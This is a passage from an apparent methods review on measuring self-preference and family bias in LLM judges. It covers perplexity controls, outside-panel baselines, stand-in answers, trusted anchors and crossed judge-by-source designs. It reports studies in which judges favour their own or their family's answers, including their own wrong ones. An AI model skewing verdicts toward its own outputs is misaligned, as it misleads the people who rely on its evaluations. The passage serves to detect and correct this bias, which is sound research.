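Self-preference therefore persisted under the control for code, was barely present for medical chat, and was absent for simple instructions. The LiveCodeBench figure is good evidence that perplexity, measured this way, does not fully explain self-preference. It is weaker evidence against familiarity, because a band containing a quarter of all answers is wide, and the judge's own answers may still be the most predictable ones in it. The researchers also asked the judges to identify their own answers. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they did not, although the gap was smaller on the other benchmarks.

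Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, applied the same reasoning to a preference for English. They took multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages and asked judges to pick between a correct and an incorrect answer, sometimes in different languages. If judges favour English only because they find it more predictable, language should not help predict their choices once perplexity is known. For the judge M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between the difference in perplexity and the preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4. At the same difference in perplexity, this judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. Adding language to a regression on perplexity improved the fit, most for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba.

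Some of that improvement may be measurement error. A correct answer can have high perplexity because the judge would have phrased it differently. Zhou and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's style and measured perplexity only over the words that carried the answer. They warn that the remaining noise may understate the effect of perplexity and overstate the effect of language. The same caution applies to any preference that remains after controls in a study like this, because controlling for a variable measured with error removes only part of that variable's effect.

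*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reduction from controlling for perplexity. Judges from four open-weight families compared answers from all four families, but never answers they had written themselves. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's family and −1.38 for the rest, which corresponds to perplexities of about 2 and 4. In a regression that controlled for estimated quality, style and length, belonging to the judge's family raised an answer's odds of winning by 35% (a coefficient of 0.299). Adding the difference in log-probability to the regression reduced the coefficient by 61% to 0.116, a 12% increase in the odds, which was still statistically significant (p = 0.006).

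Awuni and colleagues decline to say that familiarity causes 61% of family preference, for three reasons. First, something else, such as shared training data, might make an answer both easier for the judge to predict and more likely to be preferred. Second, familiarity may reflect qualities that the judge should reward. Third, in models of this kind, a coefficient can change when the analyst adds any variable that predicts the outcome, even one unrelated to family. Suppose the log-odds start at −2 on half the questions and +2 on the other half, and family adds exactly 1 on every question. An analysis that ignores the two kinds of question finds a family effect of only 0.45, while one that accounts for them finds 1. Adding an unrelated variable usually raises the coefficient in this way, so this is unlikely to have caused the fall in the family coefficient, but it does mean that the 61% is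 not a share of the effect.

### Mediator or confounder

Whether an auditor should control for perplexity at all depends on why the answers differ in perplexity. Take a judge that scores ten answers by its own model and ten by a rival:

| | Perplexity | Own answers | Rival's answers | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable answers | 3 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Unpredictable answers | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

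The judge's own answers average 7.6 and the rival's 6.4, a gap of 1.2. The gap disappears among answers of equal perplexity.

The predictable answers may be predictable because they are clearly written. Suppose they deserve their 8 and the others deserve their 6. Then the judge has made no mistakes and its own model really is better by 1.2 points, but an auditor who corrected the scores for perplexity would wrongly rank the two models as equal.

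But the same table could come from a biased judge. Suppose all twenty answers deserve a 6, and the predictable ones just use phrases that the judge would use. Then the whole 1.2-point gap is bias, and controlling for perplexity hides it. Perplexity is a mediator here, so holding it fixed tests only whether the judge favours its own answers for reasons besides predictability. That helps to find the mechanism of a bias, but a judge can pass this test and still give its own model 1.2 points too many.

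Real data probably mix the two cases. The causal graph in *Perplexity Trap* (2025), a study of search systems, includes both. Rewriting a document with a language model lowers its perplexity, which raises the system's estimate of its relevance. The document's meaning also affects its perplexity and its true relevance.

Because both style and clarity can lower perplexity, matching on perplexity can even hide a bias unrelated to predictability. Suppose a house style and clear writing each lower perplexity by the same amount, and only the judge's own model uses the house style. An unclear answer from that model may then have the same perplexity as a clear answer from a rival. The clear answer deserves 8 and the unclear one 6, but the judge adds 2 points for the layout that comes with the house style. Both answers get 8, so the matched comparison shows no favouritism.

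Some evidence suggests that better text tends to have lower perplexity. Stureborg and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings of news summaries with those of human experts. Summaries that the experts gave the lowest mark for relevance had an average perplexity of 7.5, and those they gave the top mark averaged 6.3. For GPT-4's ratings, the averages were 8.4 and 5.5. GPT-4's marks followed perplexity more closely, but the experts also gave higher marks to more predictable summaries. Removing the whole association would therefore remove some credit that the experts thought was deserved.

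The strength of the link also depends on the criterion. Ohi and colleagues measured the correlation between a sentence's likelihood and how much a judge overrated it. When GPT-3.5 judged sentences written from structured data, the correlation was 0.43 for relevance and 0.26 for fluency. They suggest that it was lower for fluency because likelihood is itself closely related to fluency. Controlling for perplexity therefore risks removing more real quality when the standard includes good prose than when it covers only factual content.

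### Perplexity as a stand-in for familiarity

Perplexity can also miss familiarity because it averages over all the tokens and because it measures how well a model predicts a text, which may not be what determines the score. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, studied search systems that choose between human-written passages and Llama 2 rewrites with the same meaning. One system, Contriever, favored the human passages before supervised training but favored the rewrites after training on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search data. The passages had not changed, so their perplexity under a separate language model could not explain the switch.

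Xion and Nejdl then attached a token-predicting layer to the trained search systems to measure perplexity from the systems' internal representations. This perplexity agreed with the systems' relevance judgments only about as often as chance. The result does not refute the findings on model judges, because it comes from search systems and a layer added afterwards may predict tokens badly. It is more relevant to reward models, which also return a score instead of predicting the next token. An auditor would have to take perplexities from the language model that the reward model was trained from, and training on preferences may have changed what the model rewards.

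Closed judges require a similar substitution. Stureborg and colleagues used an older GPT-3 model to compute perplexities for GPT-4's ratings, and Ohi and colleagues used Llama 2's likelihoods for GPT-3.5. In Ohi and colleagues' results, GPT-3.5's overrating correlated more strongly with Llama 2's likelihoods than Llama 2's own overrating did (0.38 against 0.17 across all criteria in the same task). A substitute like this probably captures how predictable a text is to language models in general, but it cannot show what is familiar to a particular judge, which an explanation of self-preference needs. Pombal and colleagues used no substitutes, so their perplexity analysis leaves out GPT-5, which had by far the highest ratio on LiveCodeBench.

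### Overlap and length

Comparing answers at equal perplexity requires both the judge's own answers and other models' answers at each perplexity level. Pombal and colleagues found that judges' own answers rarely fell in the less predictable quarters. In the third quarter on LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 17.6 with an interval from 0 to 44, so wide that the estimate is almost uninformative. The usable evidence comes from the most predictable quarter, where the other models' answers may be unusual. If another model's answer is as predictable to the judge as the judge's own, it might be especially formulaic and so a poor guide to how the judge treats that model's ordinary work. A regression still returns a single number when the two groups barely overlap, but only by assuming that the same relationship holds where there are no answers to compare.

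The measure of predictability also depends on length. Ohi and colleagues used the total log-probability of a text, which falls with every token. At an average of −1 per token, a 100-token answer scores −100 and a 200-token answer scores −200, so the longer answer looks less familiar even though its tokens are equally predictable on average. Averaging per token, as perplexity does, removes this effect but can make longer answers look more familiar, because later words are often easier to predict from the earlier ones. Awuni and colleagues measured only the first 400 characters of each answer. This makes answers of different lengths easier to compare, but it covers only about 70 words and gives a model's stock openings more weight than they would have over the full text.

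Self-preference may also change with answer length. Across all twelve judges in the study by Pombal and colleagues, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own answers and 5.32 for the longest quarter. On HealthBench it rose from 0.96 to 1.10, and IFEval showed no clear trend. The researchers suggest that longer answers are harder to check. If so, anyone who controls for perplexity but not length may mistake the effect of the difficulty of finding errors in long answers for the effect of familiarity, or the reverse.

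### What the human comparison adds and assumes

Human ratings provide information about quality that a judge's verdicts lack. If people and the judge both prefer predictable answers, but the judge prefers them more strongly, the excess may be bias. Human ratings can also reveal a bias that all the judges share. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five language models chose between two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a model. The models picked GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people picked them 36% of the time. Comparing the models only with one another would have shown broad agreement.

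Treating the excess as bias assumes that the human ratings are right on average at each level of perplexity and no noisier than the judge's. Random mistakes alone can make a fair judge look biased. Suppose the more predictable answer is truly better in 80% of the pairs in some bin. A perfect judge picks it 80% of the time, but voters who choose wrongly in one pair out of five pick it only 68% of the time. The judge then seems to reward predictability more than people do, although it is only more accurate. Wataoka and colleagues compared their judges with single votes by Chatbot Arena visitors, so voter error could explain some of the difference they found.

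Human annotators also have biases. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests that they may be more likely to believe confident or complex wording. If a judge ignores that kind of wording, its ratings differ from theirs because of the annotators' error. Annotators may also share the judge's bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a "typicality bias", in which human annotators systematically prefer familiar text to novel alternatives. In that case, some of the reward for familiarity cancels out when the two sets of ratings are compared, so the comparison underestimates the judge's bias.

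## Comparing with matched stand-ins and small trusted standards

An auditor cannot tell from a judge's verdicts alone how much of an answer's lead comes from quality and how much from bias, so the auditor needs a separate measure of quality. The perplexity studies mostly used human ratings, which can be noisy. For mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, a program can check each answer, which gives a cleaner measure. For open-ended questions, researchers have used other models' verdicts or collected a small set of answers whose quality they trust.

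### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions came from MATH500 (mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions of fact) and MBPP+ (short programming tasks). Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The researchers then looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, and calculated two rates:

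$$\text{legitimate ratio} = \frac{\text{chose its own answer, which was right}}{\text{chose its own answer}}$$

$$\text{harmful propensity} = \frac{\text{chose its own answer, which was wrong}}{\text{its own answer was wrong}}$$

When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on MATH500, it was right 97% of the time (its legitimate ratio), but when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time (its harmful propensity). Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three benchmarks. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models favour themselves mostly because their answers are better.

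The legitimate ratio is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If a judge's own answer is the right one in 96 of 100 such pairs, it will score 96% by always choosing its own answer, without reading either one. The harmful propensity avoids this problem, but it covers only questions that the judge got wrong. A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia will prefer "Sydney" to "Canberra" whoever wrote it, so its harmful propensity will be high even if it has no preference for its own text.

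### Subtracting an outside verdict

Open questions have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* uses a panel of three outside models instead: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The panel's majority verdict on each pair counts as the "gold" judgment. The DBG score is the win rate that a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that the panel gives the same answers. If $\delta$ is the lead in quality of the judge's answer and $b$ is the judge's bias towards it, the score estimates

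$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\big]$$

Subtracting the panel's win rate can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. From these two figures, Qwen seems to favour itself slightly. But the panel gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so its DBG score is −2.2 points, which means Qwen rated its own answers lower than the panel did.

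However, a judge can also differ from the panel because it judges badly. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, had a DBG score of 41.7 points when it compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. If its answers deserved to win 8% of the time, a judge choosing at random would pick them 50% of the time, and the DBG score would be 42 without any self-preference. The paper finds that larger models are less biased, but their lower scores may partly reflect better judging.

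DBG scores are also hard to compare across pairings. By the formula, a bias of 0.5 adds 12 percentage points to the win rate when the two answers are equally good, but only 2 when the judge's answer leads by 3. A strong model paired with a weak one will have a low score even if its bias is large.

The derivation assumes that the panel's own biases are small or cancel out. As a check, people compared Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to 100 instructions. They agreed with the panel on 74% of the instructions, and the larger model's win rate was 63% according to people and 66% according to the panel. Since both models are Llamas, this check could not show whether the panel prefers one family's style to another's. If a judge's answers deserve a 50% win rate, the judge gives them 60%, and a panel with similar tastes gives them 58%, the DBG score will show only 2 points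 of a 10-point bias.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used outside judges to find answers of equal quality. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 2,000 answers by 20 models on a scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers to the same question as equal if their average scores were within 0.25. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer in these pairs and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs that did not include its answers. To exclude judges that were guessing, they required each one to choose correctly in at least 80% of pairs with a gap of 2.5 points or more. In contrast to *Beyond the Surface*, they found that more capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more biased.

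The matching is cheap but rough. The scoring cost $78, against an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotation. But the two outside judges' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 on average, twice the gap within which two answers count as equal. When three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, their groups agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs. The researchers had chosen difficult pairs for this test.

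### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) address the "Sydney" problem with the Evaluator Quality Baseline, which tests how a judge votes when another model has made the mistake.

Take a question $x$ on which the judge $J$ gave a worse answer than a reference model $R$. Find another model $K$ whose answer was also worse than $R$'s, and use it as a stand-in. Let $v_{\text{own}}(x)$ be the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over $R$'s answer, averaged over both orders. Let $v_{\text{other}}(x)$ be the same probability when $K$'s answer takes the place of the judge's own. The difference is

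$$d(x) = v_{\text{own}}(x) - v_{\text{other}}(x)$$

If several models qualify as stand-ins, the second term is the average of the votes for their answers. The mean of $d$ over all $N$ such questions is the judge's surplus preference for its own inferior answers. A one-sided paired t-test then checks whether the surplus is greater than zero:

$$t = \frac{\text{mean of } d}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(d)/N}}$$

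Here is the calculation for an invented judge that got five questions wrong:

| Question | Vote for its own wrong answer | Vote for the stand-in's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.12 |

The judge gives its own wrong answers 60% of the vote and other models' wrong answers 48%, so the surplus is only 12 points, which is weaker self-preference than the 60% alone would suggest. The standard error is 4.6 points, so $t$ is 2.6 and the p-value is about 0.03.

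Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to four earlier studies:

- From Chen and colleagues, they took the mathematics, factual and programming questions, where answer keys and tests show which answers are wrong.
- From *Beyond the Surface*, they took general instructions, questions that test truthfulness and translations from German. The same panel of three models decided which answer was worse.
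- Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 compare summaries of news articles. GPT-5.2 decided which summary was worse.
- Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested whether changing the wording of answers reduces self-preference. The reproduction used their reading-comprehension questions, which have an answer key.

Altogether there were 54 combinations of a judge and a dataset, and the surplus was statistically significant in 28 of them. Two Llama models gave opposite results on MMLU:

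| Judge | Vote for its own wrong answers | Vote for stand-ins' wrong answers (implied) | Surplus | Questions | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points | 58 | < 0.0001 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 points | 210 | 1.000 |

The large model preferred its own mistakes to others', while the small one did the reverse. The baseline also supports the coin-toss explanation of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct's high DBG score. On AlpacaEval, that model gave its own losing answers 49.8% of the vote, with a surplus of −0.2 points.

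Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, but the effect of reasoning was inconsistent when measured against the baseline. Llama-3.3-70B's surplus on MMLU fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points, while Qwen2.5-7B's surplus on MATH500 rose from 9.4 to 18.9. Reasoning may help a judge spot wrong answers in general without making it treat its own wrong answers the same as others'.

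### What the 89.6% figure counts

Roytburg and colleagues give 89.6% as their main result but describe it in three ways. In the paper, it is the average share of measured self-preference that evaluator uncertainty accounts for. On the ICML conference's page for *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, the abstract links it to "total self-preference probability mass". According to the lay summary on the same page, the signature of real self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances.

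The paper's table of results fits the first description. For each combination of judge and dataset, it gives the percentage by which the judge's vote for its own losing answers falls after the subtraction. For Llama-3.3-70B, the vote falls from 65.4 to 23.3, a reduction of 64%. For Llama-3.2-3B, it falls from 18.7 to −12.6, a reduction of 167%. The plain average of the reductions over the 50 combinations without news summaries is 89.6%, within rounding. Including the four news combinations raises it to 93.5%.

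The figure is therefore an average percentage reduction, not a share of instances. Every combination counts equally, and reductions can exceed 100%. Of the 54 combinations, 26 (48%) showed no significant surplus. The starting number does not measure bias, since any fallible judge sometimes votes for its own bad answers, so the figure does not mean that only a tenth of a real bias survived. In the invented example the reduction is 80%, from 60 points to 12, but a surplus of 12 points could still change many verdicts.

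### Whether the stand-in is a fair match

The method matches answers by outcome, but two answers with the same outcome can differ in quality. A mathematical solution with one slip in the last line and a solution that starts from the wrong formula both count as wrong. A strong model's failures are more likely to be near misses, so a fair judge might prefer them to a weaker model's failures. That would produce a positive surplus for large models and a negative one for small models, much like the two Llama results.

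The news summaries may show the same problem in reverse. GPT-4 gave its own losing summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles 49% of the vote and the stand-ins' losing summaries about 67%. Its stand-ins were Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer than GPT-4, and their summaries may have been better. If those summaries deserved 28 points more, GPT-4 could favour itself by 10 points and still show a surplus of −18.

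Roytburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the win rates of judges and those of their stand-ins. This shows that the models were of similar strength on average, not that their wrong answers were equally bad. More usefully, they repeated the analysis on the three checkable datasets with stricter rules for choosing stand-ins. These are the surpluses, in percentage points, of the three judges with the largest effects under any of the rules, with standard errors in brackets:

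| Judge | All stand-ins | The two closest in accuracy | Same wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 (1.7) | 7.9 (3.8) | 7.9 (2.5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 (1.7) | 3.9 (3.9) | 11.8 (2.4) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 (1.8) | 2.1 (3.2) | 13.5 (2.3) |

All three surpluses shrink when the stand-ins have similar accuracy, and two are no longer distinguishable from zero, though some of the uncertainty comes from having fewer comparisons under this rule. All three remain clear when the stand-ins reached the same wrong final answer. This second rule directly addresses the "Sydney" problem, since the judge's mistaken belief supports both answers equally. The result is the paper's best evidence that these judges prefer their own way of explaining an answer, although their explanations might also be better.

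The judge may also find a stand-in's answer familiar. If familiarity adds 20 points to the judge's vote for its own answer and 15 points to its vote for a stand-in with a similar style, the subtraction leaves only 5 points. Excluding stand-ins from the judge's own family changed the average surplus by only about 0.3 points, so family resemblance probably hides little of the effect. But models from different families can also write alike, and a liking for machine-written prose in general would cancel out completely. The baseline measures how much more a judge favours its own answers than other models' answers, which may be much less than the total effect of familiarity.

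On open tasks, the method also depends on the panel that decides which answers lost. The panel's members agreed fairly well (kappa 0.60 to 0.68, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is complete agreement), but shared taste can produce agreement as easily as good judgement can. If the panel undervalues plain writing, some votes counted as undeserved self-preference will be correct. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that the panel's labels may contain other biases and recommend human labels for future work.

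### Small sets of trusted answers

An auditor who does not trust a panel can collect a few anchors, which are answers or pairs of answers whose quality is known independently of the judge. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu and colleagues use anchors to decide whether to apply the length correction that helped on some datasets and hurt on others. They get trusted verdicts on a few pairs from people or a stronger judge, and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected one does.

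They tested this "trusted-anchor gate" with five judges on 60 pools of answers. In some pools length was irrelevant to quality, so correction was warranted, and in others longer answers really were better. They drew 100 random sets of anchors for each pool, which gave 6,000 decisions for each number of anchors:

| Number of anchors | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful corrections in 6,000 decisions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
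| How often the gate applied a warranted correction | 22% | 34% | 49% | 59% | 51% |
| Best answers found in pools that warranted correction | 67% | 70% | 73% | 76% | 74% |

The gate almost never applied a harmful correction. It made no mistakes in 6,000 decisions, but those decisions came from 60 pools with 100 draws each, and draws from the same pool are not independent. The evidence is therefore better counted as 60 pools without a mistake. If the gate failed in 6% of pools, the chance of seeing no mistakes in 60 pools would be only about 2.4%, so Xu and colleagues put the upper limit on the failure rate at 6.0%.

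This caution makes the gate miss many useful corrections. With 40 anchors, it skipped 41% of warranted corrections. It found 76% of the best answers in those pools, while always correcting would have found 85%. One reason may be that many random anchors are uninformative. Correcting for length hardly changes the order of two long answers, so a trusted verdict on such a pair gives little evidence about whether to correct. In a pool of 30 answers, half of them long, only 225 of the 435 pairs contain a long answer and a short one. Choosing anchors from those pairs should make the same number of labels more useful.

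Labeling forty anchors with a strong judge costs about $0.14, ten times the $0.014 it cost the cheap judge to evaluate an entire pool. The extra expense is easier to justify if the auditor can reuse the pool. Physicians' labels would cost far more, but a strong model's labels are only as trustworthy as the model itself. If the suspected bias is family preference, a stronger model from the same family would be a poor source of anchors.

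An auditor could also use anchors to measure a bias directly, by showing the judge pairs that experts consider equally good and counting how often it picks the answer from its own family. With 40 such pairs, a fair judge's rate would typically differ from 50% by about 8 points through chance alone, so the auditor could probably detect a 70–30 split but not a 55–45 one.

The choice of anchors matters too. Experts agree most readily on pairs where one answer is clearly better, but a moderate bias rarely changes a judge's verdict on those pairs. A judge can therefore pass an audit made up of easy pairs and still favour answers from its own model family whenever two answers are close in quality.

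### Whether the judge can recognise a good anchor

If a judge cannot tell good answers from bad ones, we can learn little about its bias from how it rates anchors. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tested whether judges can tell the difference, as part of a study of how they react to other models' opinions. Four small open-weight judges rated one known-correct and one known-wrong answer to each of 1,500 questions, 500 from each of three benchmarks, on a scale from 1 to 5.

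| | Known-correct answers | Known-wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge does not see the correct answer | 3.91 | 2.32 | 1.59 |
| Judge sees the correct answer | 4.90 | 1.60 | 3.30 |

When the judges could see the correct answer, they gave known-correct answers a 4 or a 5 in 97.5% of cases, but without it they did so in only 73.3%. The researchers' statistical model of the ratings passed its convergence checks, which test whether the software has reached a stable estimate. Those checks did not detect that the ratings were a weak measure of quality.

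An audit of open questions has no correct answer to show the judge, so it has to rely on something like the smaller gap. Even the larger gap is not strong evidence of good judgement, because the known-correct answer was the benchmark's own and the judge only had to notice that two texts matched. Guerra and colleagues still used the ratings made with the correct answer shown to define the scale for all the other answers, which the judges had rated without seeing the correct answer. This assumes that a judge uses the scale the same way in both conditions, and the difference between the gaps is a reason to doubt that.

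The average score gap between known-correct and known-wrong answers also helps show how serious a bias is. If familiarity adds one point to a score, that is 63% of a gap of 1.59 but only 30% of a gap of 3.30.

### From checkable tasks to open ones

The cleanest results come from mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while auditors mostly worry about tasks such as advice and summaries. Chen and colleagues give two reasons to expect the findings to carry over to those tasks. First, the likely causes of self-preference, such as the probabilities a model gives to familiar styles and the effects of its training, are properties of the model and don't depend on whether anyone can check the answer. Second, many open tasks have checkable parts. A persuasive essay makes factual claims, and a judge that favors its own factual errors elsewhere may well do so in an essay.

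The results of Roytburg and colleagues allow a partial test of this, because some judges appear in both kinds of task. These are the surpluses, in percentage points, of the three judges with results on all six datasets shown:

| Judge | MATH500 | MBPP+ | MMLU | AlpacaEval | Translation | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 | 6.6 | 10.3 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 11.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 9.1 |
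| Gemma-2-9B | −1.6 | 0.0 | −5.9 | 22.9 | 8.1 | 12.3 |

Qwen's surplus was positive on all six datasets, as Chen and colleagues would predict. Gemma had no positive surplus on the three checkable datasets, but it had a significant positive surplus on each of the other three, where the panel of models decided which answer was worse. An auditor who had tested Gemma only on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions would have missed its preference for its own answers to general instructions. However, equal outcomes match answers less closely on open tasks, and the panel may have its own biases, so the measurement may account for some of the increase in Gemma's surplus.

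The two kinds of task may differ because a judge that can work out the right answer has something to go on besides style. On an open question with several defensible answers, familiarity may decide the choice instead. In the medical-chat benchmark HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found comparatively little self-preference on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify than most of the others. Gemma-4B overrated its own answers there by nearly 11 points, while the Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or their family.

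But self-preference is not always stronger on open tasks. Roytburg and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B had a surplus of 20.0 points on MATH500, where an answer key settles which solutions are right. On the open tasks, only Gemma's surplus on AlpacaEval was larger. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports no self-preference on a task with no correct answer when the judges did not know who had made each selection. Ten models judged sets of narrative constraints that models had selected from a shared pool, so there was no prose style to recognise, although each model's selections still had a detectable pattern. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, a small preference for other models' selections remained.

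Self-preference on checkable tasks is therefore a good reason to suspect a judge of bias on open ones, but it does not show how large that bias will be. A clean result on checkable tasks is even weaker evidence about open ones, as Gemma's scores suggest. To find out how a judge treats advice or summaries, an auditor needs at least some trusted judgments of the same kind of text.

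## Crossing every judge with every source of answers

An auditor without trusted judgments can still compare judges with one another. If four judges grade the same answers, quality alone cannot explain why one scores an answer higher than the other three. A crossed design extends this comparison to a whole evaluation by having every judge grade answers from every source, where a source is a model or a family of models.

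### Splitting a score into four parts

Let $Y_{jc}$ be the average score that judge $j$ gives to answers from source $c$. We can write it as

$$Y_{jc} = \mu + a_j + b_c + g_{jc}$$

Here $\mu$ is the general mean, $a_j$ is the judge's leniency, and $b_c$ is the source's standing, or how far its answers score above or below average across all the judges. The interaction, $g_{jc}$, is what this judge adds for this source beyond the judge's leniency and the source's standing. Family preference should appear as a positive interaction where judge and source belong to the same family. To give the terms definite values, statisticians require the leniencies and the standings each to sum to zero, and the interactions to sum to zero for every judge and for every source.

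In this invented example, one judge from each of three families rates all three families' answers out of 10. Family A writes the best answers and family C the worst, while A's judge is the strictest and C's the most lenient. The interaction is 0.4 between each judge and its own family, and −0.2 between each judge and each of the other two families.

| | Answers from A | Answers from B | Answers from C |
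|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from A | 6.4 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Judge from B | 6.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Judge from C | 7.8 | 6.8 | 6.4 |

The obvious way to look for family preference is to read along a row. Judge A gives its own family 6.4 and the others an average of 4.3, a lead of 2.1. Judge C gives its own family 0.9 less than the others. So A looks heavily biased and C looks modest, although their preferences are identical. With $n$ families, the algebra for family $f$ is

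$$Y_{ff} - \operatorname*{mean}_{c \neq f} Y_{fc} = \frac{n}{n-1}\,(b_f + g_{ff})$$

The judge's leniency cancels because it applies to the whole row. The family's standing $b_f$ does not cancel, so a judge from a strong family looks biased toward its own family. The leading factor appears because the other standings must sum to $-b_f$ and the other interactions must sum to $-g_{ff}$.

Reading down a column holds the answers fixed and changes the judge:

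$$Y_{ff} - \operatorname*{mean}_{j \neq f} Y_{jf} = \frac{n}{n-1}\,(a_f + g_{ff})$$

The column comparison cancels the family's standing and the quality of its answers, but not the judge's leniency. In the example, it gives −0.9 for the strict judge A and 2.1 for the lenient judge C. To isolate the interaction in ratings, the auditor has to remove both standing and leniency. For A's own cell, this means subtracting the row mean (5.0) and the column mean (7.0) from 6.4, then adding back the general mean (6.0), which leaves 0.4.

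### Four families judging one another

Pairwise comparison removes leniency because a judge that has to pick a winner cannot score both answers highly. Awuni and colleagues, whose log-probability analysis appears among the perplexity controls, used pairwise comparison in their crossed design. Four judges, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, compared answers from each of the six pairs of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

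The researchers scored a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then averaged the two orders. Each judge's average support is therefore 50%, so only source standing and interaction can vary. The table shows the support each family received, with the row and column comparisons in percentage points.

| Family | Strength in Bradley–Terry model | Support from own family's judge | Average support from other judges | Row comparison | Column comparison |
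|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.190 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 0.052 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma | −0.060 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Yi | −0.182 | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | 7.6 |

The column comparison gives Qwen and Yi the same lift, 7.6 points, whereas the row comparison makes Qwen's judge look strongly biased and Yi's look fair. Yi's judge rated its family about level with its rivals, but the other three judges placed it well below them. The correlation with the families' strength is 0.95 for the row comparison and −0.24 for the column comparison. Four families are too few for either correlation to mean much alone, but the algebra already shows that the row comparison includes strength. The same mistake is easy to make in the constraint-selection experiment of *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, where the model with the largest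 raw preference for its own selections also ranked near the top with almost every other judge.

The average lift was 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4, and a rerun with smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave 6.6. The lift depends considerably on the panel, falling to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge. It also depends on how Awuni and colleagues treated answer order. They counted a pair as a draw if the judge changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, which happened in 55.4% of pairs. Among the pairs with a consistent verdict, the lift was 21.1 points, but these pairs are not a random sample because some judges were much more consistent than others.

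Pairwise support is also zero-sum, so one family's lift includes some of the other judges' favouritism. Suppose Llama's judge is neutral and the other three each give their own family 6 points too many, taking 2 from each rival. Llama then receives 2 points too few from each of those judges, so its neutral judge shows a lift of 2 points. If all four judges take points evenly from their rivals, the reported lifts correspond to own-family preferences of about 6.9 points for Gemma, 6.0 for Qwen and Yi, and only 1.3 for Llama. Since the interval for Llama's lift runs from 0.7 to 6.0, its judge may have no own-family preference.

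Awuni and colleagues checked their result against human verdicts. Two researchers, blind to who wrote the answers, agreed on 266 of 400 pairs, and all four judges had given verdicts on 248 of these. On those 248 pairs, the regression coefficient for sharing a family with the judge was 0.370 without the human verdict in the regression and 0.382 with it.

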